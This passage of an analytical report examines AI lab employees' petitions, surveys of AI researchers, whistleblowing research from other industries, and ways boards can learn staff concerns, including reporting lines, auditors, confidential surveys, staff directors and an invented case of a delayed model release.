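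Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Aiken and colleagues showed each respondent one of five hypothetical contracts. For a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to take part. Only 42% were willing to work on augmented reality headsets for American soldiers, a project much like Microsoft's HoloLens contract, but that was eight of the 19 people who saw that version. Across all the contracts, respondents rarely considered resigning or protesting in public. If they disliked a project, they were more likely to say they would avoid working on it or tell a superior.

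The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. One asked about a headset and the other about weapons that kill without a human decision, and many of Zhang and colleagues' respondents were academics who did not depend on a company for their jobs. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reported that a RAND study also found the gap between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley could be bridged.

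The low response rates are a bigger problem. The 38% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points by the usual formula, but that holds only if the people who didn't reply have the same opinions as those who did. The true share among everyone Aiken and colleagues emailed could be anywhere from about 1%, if none of the people who didn't reply felt positive about Pentagon work, to about 98%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, and the response rate hardly changed when some invitations left out national security, so the subject probably wasn't why people didn't reply. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who worked in industry were less likely to respond, so the results are less useful for judging the views of company staff.

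### Risk, pace and trust

More recent surveys have asked about the dangers of AI itself. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe (Fortune, 2026). The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, published after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, was therefore not far from the typical view in his field, though it covered only one decade.

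By autumn 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. The result may not apply to lab employees if few of the respondents work at the labs, because people who think the work should stop may be less likely to take a job there.

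Of the 75 people who answered Aiken and colleagues' question about trust in 2020, more than three quarters trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted American tech companies in general. They can't all have worked for unusually trustworthy companies. People may choose employers they trust, or become loyal to them, and either would lead insiders to judge their own lab too kindly.

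Frontier labs survey their staff about what AI can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's plan to survey employees about future developments such as "capability gains and benchmark results". Neither survey would show whether staff thought the company was moving too fast.

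### Objections that never become public

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) invited software engineers to describe ethical concerns about systems they had been asked to work on. They received 115 responses over 87 days in 2022 and interviewed 21 respondents. Engineers mentioned military uses most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14) and advertising (13).

Many workers had objected in ways that outsiders would never notice. One, whose employer wanted to get around spam filters, deliberately wrote poor software. Others pretended to do the work, moved to another project or turned down a job. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update. Managers then reconsidered the update, though there had been no petition, resignation or news story.

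Narrow concerns were easier to raise than broad ones. When an engineer reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes, the company welcomed the report and investigated. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to the whole business and saw no point in telling the founders, because he would have been asking them to close it. Similarly, a lab researcher who finds a badly designed test has a good reason to tell a manager, while one who thinks nobody should build superintelligence may see little point in complaining before leaving.

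Money and visas also affected who could object. One interviewee could afford to leave because of a life insurance payment after a parent's death. Another explained that Indian engineers on H-1B work visas who lose a job must quickly find a new one or leave the United States. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their numbers don't measure how common such concerns are.

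IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research from Oslo that found over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most engineers also said they would ignore the problem when put in a compromising position. This gives only a rough idea of AI workers' views, because the respondents were software developers in general and regret about a project can be mild.

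Kapoor, Sun and colleagues interviewed 29 protest organisers in the American tech industry for *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022). The organisers' worries included retaliation, conflict with colleagues and leaks to management. An organiser who fears leaks will probably approach trusted friends first, so the early names on a petition may come from one social circle, and sympathetic colleagues outside it may not hear of the petition.

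Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers at 28 workplaces for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025). Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team withheld some results that companies might use against unions. The findings help explain how campaigns work, but the team chose interviewees who had already decided to act.

### Counting protests

Collective Action in Tech, an organising and research project, keeps an archive of protests by technology workers. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) uses the archive to study the years 2010 to 2020. Of more than 300 actions, 25 directly involved AI, and 10 of those were protests against specific contracts.

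The archive includes an event only if at least two current or recent tech workers act together on an issue that matters to the wider public, and take it to people outside the group. Management can't have started it, and a news outlet must have reported it. A lone resignation like Coxon's would not normally qualify, nor would the hospital engineer's refusal. But Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define AI workers broadly enough to include Instacart shoppers, whose pay an algorithm helps to set, so some of the 25 actions have little to do with the people who build AI.

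Each event counts once, whatever its size. In June 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Their refusal counts as one action, and so does the Maven letter, which thousands of people signed. Yet nine engineers who refuse to build something the company needs may have more influence than thousands who sign a letter.

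The archive also depends on what reporters cover. Its founders searched only in English, and 58% of the actions up to 2020 took place at seven large American companies. Reporters may not cover a protest at a small supplier that they would cover at Google. If more of them start covering tech workers, the count will rise even if the workers behave as before. The project's stated aim is to build "a counter-power" to the industry, so its members have a reason to look hard for protests.

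Several studies rely on this archive, including Boag et al. (2022) and *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025), so any gaps in it could affect all of them. Tan and colleagues found that when workers at a company protested over social issues, they were more likely to campaign over pay and conditions six months to a year later. They argue that the first protest brings employees together and creates conflict with managers, which leads to labour organising. Google DeepMind roughly fits this pattern, since staff signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024 and sought union representation in April 2025, although military work was also one of the union's issues.

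### What share of staff signed

A count of signatures means little without the number of people who could have signed. In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously published an open letter about the company's AI plans (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They accused Amazon of abandoning its climate goals, pushing staff to use AI while planning to cut jobs, and helping to build a surveillance state. They asked for renewable power for every data centre, a say in how Amazon uses AI, and a promise that its AI would not be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon called the climate accusation "categorically false".

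The signers had mixed motives. Their objections to surveillance and deportation were moral, but many signers also had a financial stake because Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before.

| Letter | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | 4,000 | 88,000 | 4.5% |
| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | 290 | 130,000 | 0.2% |
| Google, Timnit Gebru, 2020 | 2,695 | 135,000 at Alphabet | 2% |
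| OpenAI, Sam Altman's return, 2023 | 738 | 770 | 96% |
| Amazon, AI plans, 2025 | 1,000 | 1.53 million in all | 0.07% |
| The same letter | 1,000 | 350,000 in corporate jobs | 0.3% |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | 600 | 200,000 at Alphabet | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 533 | 5,300 | 10% |

Several of these figures are rounded, and the Anthropic row compares signatures from July with the company's size in November. The second Amazon share is too high because the signers included Whole Foods cashiers, who are not among the 350,000 corporate staff.

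The share of OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* depends heavily on the size of the company's workforce, which is uncertain. The 394 signers would be almost 9% of a workforce of 4,500. But an estimate that 350 signers were about 3% of the company implies more than 10,000 employees, which would make 394 less than 4%.

The choice of comparison group can matter even more. The roughly 300 DeepMind staff in London who sought a union in April 2025 were about 0.15% of Alphabet's workforce but about 30% of the 1,000 or so people the unions wanted to represent, using headcounts from a year later.

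Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom are on its safety team. Sixty employees sign a letter saying the company tests its models badly: 30 from the safety team, 20 other researchers and 10 from the rest of the company.

| Group | Signers in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 60 of 5,000 | 1.2% |
| Researchers | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Safety team | 30 of 50 | 60% |

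The company could dismiss the signers as 1.2% of its staff, even though they include 60% of the safety team. Both figures are accurate, but the 60% is more informative for a complaint about testing, because the safety team knows how the company tests its models. If the letter were about selling AI to the military, there would be less reason to give the team's opinion special weight.

### Where surveys and petitions differ

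In both surveys and petitions, AI workers object far more to weapons than to other military work, but the surveys show wider objection. Only 4.5% of Google's staff signed the Maven letter, while 59% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents supported Google's decision to leave the project and 9% opposed it. If Google's staff had held the same views, about one in 13 of those who supported leaving would have signed. The comparison is rough because most respondents did not work at Google and the survey asked about a decision the company had already made.

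Fear of the employer can't fully explain such gaps. Most of Anthropic's staff didn't sign *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, even though management supported it and it asked for less than the slowdown that more than half of the researchers in Sandle's report favoured. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers across all the labs, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list.

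Petitions also give people no way to say that they disagree or are neutral. Aiken and colleagues found that nearly 40% of respondents were neutral about Pentagon work, which a petition would not have shown. Supporters of Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, had to write their own letter.

Surveys have the opposite weakness, since people can express a strong opinion without having to act on it. But a confidential survey at OpenAI in November 2023 might have found support for Altman below the 96% who signed for his return, because employees could have declined to back him without anyone knowing.

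## Studies of whistleblowing in other industries

Economists and accounting researchers have studied hundreds of whistleblowing cases in other industries, mostly involving fraud and unsafe workplaces. Some have also tested whether owning part of a company makes employees less likely to expose its wrongdoing. AI companies have had too few cases for statistical analysis, and surveys of AI workers can't show what happens to employees who report wrongdoing.

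### Who exposes fraud and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with lawsuits in which shareholders accused large American companies of misleading them between 1996 and 2004. They excluded suits that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the problem. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal. The scandal was already emerging when Sherron Watkins, the Enron employee whom the press called the whistleblower, came forward.

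In 64 cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, while journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%. The SEC, which is responsible for policing such fraud, exposed only 7%.

Employees were effective whistleblowers because they came across the evidence in their work, but many suffered for speaking up. In 37% of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That works out to 14 of 17 people, a small enough sample that the true rate could be quite different.

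In 29% of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had fired these employees for complaining internally or the employees had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. Since employees who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet, the sample may also understate the risk for a typical employee.

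Professional standing may also affect who speaks up. Half of the stock analysts who exposed a fraud in Dyck and colleagues' study were already on a prestigious list of top analysts, compared with about 10% of the other analysts who followed the same companies. Successful people may have less to fear from retaliation by a company, or others may take them more seriously.

### Rewards and protection

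The US False Claims Act lets people sue companies that defraud the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues used health care to test whether such rewards encourage employees to report fraud, because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The three rewards whose size the researchers knew were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

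Health-care workers might differ from others in other ways, so the gap alone doesn't prove that money caused it. The researchers checked whether heavy regulation or flatter hierarchies could explain the gap, and neither did. Groundless lawsuits were also rarer in health care, although one might expect big rewards to attract them.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had a better way to isolate the effect of money. They used decisions by some American appeals courts that increased the financial incentive to sue. Each court's rulings bind only its own region, so the researchers could compare employees there with employees elsewhere, before and after the decision. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer investigations, and the government joined a larger share of the suits. If the money had mainly attracted opportunists, the government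 would probably have joined a smaller share.

Collier reports in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* that Zheng, an accounting researcher, concluded that very high rewards can reduce whistleblowing because companies stop giving employees the information they would need to report a problem. A law like the one proposed in New York, which would give whistleblowers part of any fine, could similarly lead an AI company to tell fewer people about its test results.

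Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied what happens when losing a job becomes less painful, using large increases in US states' unemployment benefits. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. A factory's safety record does not determine its state's benefits, so more dangerous factories are unlikely to explain the rise in complaints.

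The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This supports the explanation that people had kept quiet out of fear. A state that raises benefits might also hire more safety inspectors or pass other laws that favour workers, but it is less obvious why those changes would matter mainly at companies likely to retaliate.

Legal protection may have saved lives. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) estimated that states' adoption of the public policy exception, which limits employers' freedom to fire people, explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. But the exception also protects workers who claim compensation for injuries, and employers may have made workplaces safer because they expected more claims. The share of the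 14% due to whistleblowing is therefore unknown.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. They had only 27 employee cases across the whole study period, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic's employees have had this protection only since November 2026, so it is too early to look for an effect there.

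### Share options and silence

A share option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. Companies that misreport their results usually exaggerate them, which keeps the share price up. An employee with options therefore loses money when somebody exposes the fraud. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the exposure.

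Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies use stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. They examined 784 shareholder lawsuits over misreporting at 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. The averages in the table come from a summary by Posner (2016).

| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
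|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |

Managers at the accused companies granted more options during the misreporting and fewer after its discovery, as they would if they were buying silence. But these companies had granted more than the comparison group even before the misreporting. The gap was 0.55 percentage points before the misreporting and 0.87 during it, so nearly two thirds of the 0.87-point gap existed before there was a current fraud to hide. New accounting rules midway through the period also made options less attractive to American companies in general, which may explain part of the fall after discovery.

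The more important comparison for AI labs is between accused companies with and without a whistleblower. During the misreporting, companies with a whistleblower granted options on an average of 1.37% of their shares, while those without granted 2.44%. (Both figures are below the 2.49% in the table, so this comparison must use a somewhat different sample.) Staff at companies with a whistleblower also held fewer options in total, covering 3.47% of the shares, compared with 6.14% at the other companies.

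The averages can't show whether options discouraged people from speaking, because companies that grant many options also tend to differ in other ways from those that grant few. Technology companies, for instance, have long paid staff in options, and many sell little to the government, so their employees have less chance of a reward under the False Claims Act.

In *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), a press release published by Athens CEO, Rajgopal said that even a small increase in employees' stock-based pay can make them less likely to report misconduct. The paper is more careful. According to Posner, it calls its evidence "circumstantial" because the researchers couldn't observe why employees spoke up or stayed silent. The accounting scholar Richard Sloan agreed in a *Discussion of* the paper (2016) and found the evidence puzzling in several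 respects.

Sloan suggested two other reasons why misreporting and options might occur together. A company short of cash may exaggerate its profits and also pay staff in options to save money. Or a company may inflate its share price and then use its overvalued shares as a cheap way to pay people. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both ideas on 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016, a sample not limited to fraud cases.

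Holderness and colleagues found that companies whose ordinary staff had more stock options did more to make their results look better, for example by giving customers overly generous credit. A shortage of cash or an overvalued share price didn't explain the link, which was weaker at companies with more independent boards. The researchers couldn't tell whether the staff or their bosses were responsible. Their results make Sloan's two alternative explanations less likely, but don't show that options keep employees quiet.

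*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study whose results suggest that monitors pay more attention to the quality of a company's financial reports when its ordinary staff receive large equity grants. If so, employees at such companies might expose fewer problems partly because monitors find them first.

The type of holding may matter too. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that shareholders who plan to keep their shares for years should want someone to stop a fraud before it grows. It also cites research by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) in which unrestricted stock, which the holder can sell freely, reduced whistleblowing.

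### Internal reports and lawsuits

Most employees who report a problem tell someone inside the company, and outsiders never hear about it. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained data from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. The data did not include names or the text of the reports, which concerned subjects such as harassment, theft, safety and accounting.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares companies by how actively employees used internal whistleblowing systems. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one more active than five in six others, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less money paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. More active use was not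 associated with more reports to regulators.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, although more misconduct should produce more of both. They think the reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues. But the companies that used their internal reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, and in a subsample, those with weaker governance used them less. Good managers may encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for separate reasons, and the study had no outside event, such as a change in the law, that could distinguish between these explanations.

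It is still good evidence against treating many complaints as a bad sign. If an AI lab's staff file many internal safety reports, the lab may have more problems than its competitors, or its staff may be more confident that someone will act on the reports.

### Frauds and forecasts

None of these studies shows how often whistleblowers are right. Dyck and colleagues started with apparent frauds and then looked for who had exposed them, so an employee who raised a false alarm would not appear in their sample. Almost all of the companies in the sample settled without admitting wrongdoing, and some may have been careless rather than fraudulent.

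The studies of benefits and rewards come closer to an answer. When speaking up became safer or more profitable, complaints and violations both increased, as did lawsuits and government support for them. This suggests that many people who had kept quiet knew of real problems.

But nobody can inspect a forecast such as Jacob Coxon's the way a safety inspector can visit a factory and see whether a machine lacks a guard. The research is therefore a reason to take AI employees seriously when they report a skipped test or a broken promise, but not to trust their forecasts more than those of well-informed outsiders.

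The research also has little bearing on open letters. A complaint to a regulator contains information that can lead to an inspection and a fine, whereas most petitioners state an opinion about something already public. Signing as a group also protects them. The 82% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the risk of signing a letter, especially one that the chief executive has also signed.

### Very rich whistleblowers

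Unemployment benefits hardly matter to most AI researchers. California has long capped its payments at $450 a week, normally for 26 weeks, or $11,700 in all. A well-known researcher can also find a new job within weeks, as Leike did, whereas many of the employees Dyck and colleagues studied had to change industries and some had to move to another town. The threat of dismissal should therefore silence fewer people at a frontier lab, except among junior staff and those whose visas depend on the job.

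The finding that more people speak out when they have less to lose probably still applies, but what they could lose is more likely to include shares. In May 2024, OpenAI stopped threatening the vested equity of former staff who criticised it, a change similar to the one in the unemployment-benefit study. Several of them spoke out over the following year. But they also had more to criticise, because Leike had just resigned and OpenAI was about to restructure, and there was no comparable group of former employees who remained under the threat.

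AI staff hold far more valuable stakes in their employers than the employees in these studies did. Dyck and colleagues classed option holdings as large if they averaged more than $6,699 per employee, which was true of only a quarter of companies. Anthropic employees hold an average of about $44 million in equity. If exposing a scandal cut the company's share price by 20%, the average employee would lose nearly $9 million, giving thousands of colleagues a reason to be angry with the whistleblower.

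A warning about the future may not lower the share price. Coxon's resignation evidently did not put investors off Anthropic's stock market listing that autumn. Owning shares probably discourages employees most from revealing specific facts that would frighten customers or regulators, such as a hidden security failure. These are also the facts that outsiders could check. Long-term shareholders have some reason to want such problems fixed early, but they would bear only part of the harm if a model helped someone attack a hospital or make a weapon.

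The claim by Call and colleagues that managers grant options to buy silence matters less at frontier labs, which have an obvious innocent reason to grant shares because they compete fiercely for researchers. An employee with $10 million in shares has the same reason to keep quiet whatever the company intended. The evidence that such holdings reduce whistleblowing is only correlational and comes from companies where the sums were much smaller, so nobody can say how large the effect is at OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, it is a good reason not to treat their employees' silence about a specific problem as strong evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

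## How boards can learn what staff think

Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 without expecting OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about it, and the board never properly explained the decision to them. The directors could hardly have polled staff about a secret plan, but a regular confidential survey of employees' trust in the chief executive and the board might have helped them foresee the reaction. Most of the labs' published arrangements are narrower, letting an employee report a particular concern.

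### Reporting lines and safety committees

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to a web page about OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*. OpenAI's Compliance department runs the service. Two months after it opened, the "Right to Warn" signers still asked for an anonymous way to reach people outside management.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from worries about safety. If an employee credibly reports misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, the company investigates. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If an employee reports that a model seems dangerous, Compliance and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders, the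 Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or decide that no further step is needed. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

Compliance could decline to pass an evaluator's warning to the board because the executives who approved a release had already read her results, even if they had misjudged them. Some filtering may be reasonable, since researchers often disagree about safety and a few directors can't settle every argument. But if Compliance doesn't pass the warning on, the policy gives the evaluator no right to take it to the board herself, though she may go to an outside authority without telling the company.

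AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for.

The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body that advises OpenAI's management, while the Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. The committee can stop a release, but it can only act on concerns it hears about. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 also wrote to the Mission Advisory Council, which the policy does not list as a place to send reports.

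OpenAI said in 2024 that it held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Management can't easily block a question at these sessions, but an employee may have to ask it in front of colleagues.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Under the October 2024 version of those rules, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a job Anthropic gave to co-founder Jared Kaplan. The officer had to update the board on serious cases, and a report about the officer's conduct could go to a director.

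AIWI pointed out that Anthropic's published policy on reporting violations is not a complete whistleblowing policy. An employee who thinks the rules are too weak has no violation to report. When Anthropic dropped its promise about safeguards in February 2026, it also reduced what staff could report as a breach.

In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private. None of the labs appears to publish how many safety reports its staff make or how many reach directors. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. If so, a low number of reports wouldn't show that staff have few concerns. Directors could ask every quarter for the unpublished figures and a summary of each safety concern that Compliance decided not to pass on.

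### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can pass information to the board without going through management, but only if staff can talk to the auditor freely. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that people from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company.

The four organisations assessing OpenAI have much narrower access than Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes the arrangement useless to a worried employee who doesn't want managers to know. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk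 to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Those messages can contain a lot of staff opinion. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used a set of them to describe OpenAI's internal politics. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It also said no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

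The White House accord of September 2026 would create a more direct route to directors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Under the timetable the White House announced on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by the January date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

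Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that these promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments concern models and controls, and don't require anyone to interview staff. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's dismissals showed the risks of relying on companies in this way. A board could reduce these risks by choosing the auditor itself and letting any employee speak to the auditor without the company's knowledge.

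### Ballots, surveys and exit interviews

Directors can learn about individual concerns through reporting lines, but not how many people share them. A secret ballot, like the one unions want at DeepMind, would show this, and staff could answer without fearing their colleagues or managers. But a ballot needs a simple question, and it gives a recruiter's view of a model's safety the same weight as an evaluator's.

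A board can use a confidential survey to ask more questions and see the answers by department. An outside firm should run it and keep the individual answers, because employees may doubt that their own company's survey is anonymous. For sensitive questions, the firm can use *randomised response*, a method the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one later version, each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails.

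Suppose the firm asks 1,000 people at a much larger company whether they have seen a manager hide a safety problem, and 600 say yes. About 500 of them said yes because their coin landed heads. The other 100 were among the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 20% have seen this happen. Nobody can tell from a single yes whether that person has seen a manager hide a problem. The method raises the margin of error from 2.5 percentage points to about 6. It is useless for a safety team of six, where even an ordinary anonymous survey offers little protection because a manager may recognise someone's phrasing.

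Exit interviews suit small teams better. A person who is leaving no longer needs a promotion and can explain the details, especially if the interviewer works for the board rather than the department they are leaving. At the turnover rate estimated earlier for Anthropic, an interviewer would see more than 500 people a year. The information comes late, though, and people who leave are unlikely to be typical of the staff. They may also hold back if they need a reference or still own shares.

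### Staff directors

Employees could also elect a director, who would hear what management tells the board and could question it. In Germany, staff elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, and a third in most companies with 500 to 2,000. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studies a German reform of August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations generally had to give staff a third of the board seats. The reform exempted small corporations founded after that date but kept the rule for older ones. The paper compares companies founded shortly before and after the reform, and uses companies with a different legal form, which the reform did not affect, to account for other changes over time.

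Jäger and colleagues found that companies with staff directors built up more capital and outsourced less, while wages did not rise and profitability did not clearly change. Economists had often predicted instead that owners would invest less if workers could claim more of the returns. The researchers suggested that regular communication between workers and owners might explain the extra investment, but they did not measure what directors learned.

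The result partly answers the objection that staff directors slow a company down, since a board that struggled to make decisions would probably not have invested more. But a lab may have to decide about a release within days, whereas a factory takes years to plan.

The study doesn't settle whether staff directors leak. They owe the company confidentiality like other directors, but the employees who elected them will want to know what they heard. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret in 2023. A director elected by staff would have made that harder, but might also have told the others how the staff would react.

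The German evidence is least helpful on employee shares. At Anthropic, a staff director who voted to delay a lucrative model might have to answer to thousands of employees whose shares had just lost value, so the director could end up defending those shares as strongly as any investor. A more modest option is a non-voting observer, elected by the researchers and engineers, who has sold their own shares or leaves the room when the board discusses a share sale.

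### Questions about a petition or walkout

Even a board that listens well may face a petition or walkout. Directors can ask seven questions before they respond.

1. What did the signers know? The board should count separately those who worked on the disputed model or contract.
2. What did signing cost them? They may have risked their jobs, or they may have pleased their boss.
3. What did they stand to gain? Directors can compare the date of the letter with vesting dates, bonuses and share sales.
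4. Could they decide in private? It matters who could see the list, and whether a manager asked people to sign.
5. What did management want? A signature against the chief executive's wishes is usually stronger evidence of conviction.
6. Who abstained? If the people closest to the problem did not sign, an outsider should ask them why in confidence.
7. Is the claim checkable? A director who can order a test or read the contract needn't rely on anyone's sincerity.

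The public rarely learns who abstained or how organisers collected the names. Outsiders can still ask:

- Did any of the signers work on the thing they are complaining about?
- Did management support them?
- Was a share sale or stock market listing close?
- Could a document, a test or a regulator confirm what they claim?

When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). The same standard suits the developers' critics, at least when those critics describe past events.

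### An invented case

Suppose a private lab with 2,000 employees has delayed a model for further safety tests. Its staff can sell shares to investors in three weeks, and the investors may offer less if the model is not out by then. On an internal page that everyone can see, 1,600 employees (80%) demand the model's release, and the chief executive praises them. Four of the six evaluators who tested the model for dangerous abilities tell a director in confidence that they oppose the release.

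| Question | The 1,600 signers | The four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Most have used the model but not seen the tests | They ran the tests |
| Cost | Very little | A lower price for their own shares, and trouble with managers if their names come out |
| Possible gain | A better price for their shares | Perhaps more influence for their team |
| Privacy | Everyone can see who signed | Only the director knows |
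| Management's wish | Release | Release |
| Abstainers | 400 people, for unknown reasons | Two evaluators, who may be satisfied or afraid |
| Checkable? | Yes, from the test results | Yes, by repeating the tests |

The petition is good evidence that the staff want the model released, but weak evidence that it is safe, because most of them would probably have signed whether or not it was safe. Suppose each evaluator would have a 60% chance of objecting if the model were unsafe and a 15% chance if it were safe. Four objections from six evaluators would then be about 57 times as likely if the model were unsafe. If the directors had initially put the chance that it was unsafe at 20%, Bayes' rule would raise their estimate to 93%.

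That is too high, since the evaluators ran the same tests and discussed them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their judgments, the six judgments provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. As a rough correction, the directors can raise 57 to the power of 1.7/6, which reduces it to about 3.2 and the final probability to 44%. The exact figure depends on invented inputs, but a risk near that size justifies holding the model back while someone checks.

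The board should have outsiders repeat the tests that worried the four evaluators, and ask the other two for their reasons. If the new tests show that the four were mistaken, the board can release the model despite their objections. If the tests confirm the danger, it should not release the model, even if another 300 employees sign the petition.

Meanwhile, the directors should tell staff why they are waiting and when they expect to decide. They could also ask the investors to commit to the same share price whatever the release date, and then hold a secret ballot of staff. If support fell from 80% to 50%, much of the original support probably came from money or pressure, though the ballot couldn't show which.

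The director who heard the objections also has to protect the four evaluators. In a team of six, telling the chief executive that "four evaluators object" nearly identifies them. It would be safer for the committee to routinely request the full test files for every delayed model, so that the request doesn't reveal that anyone complained.
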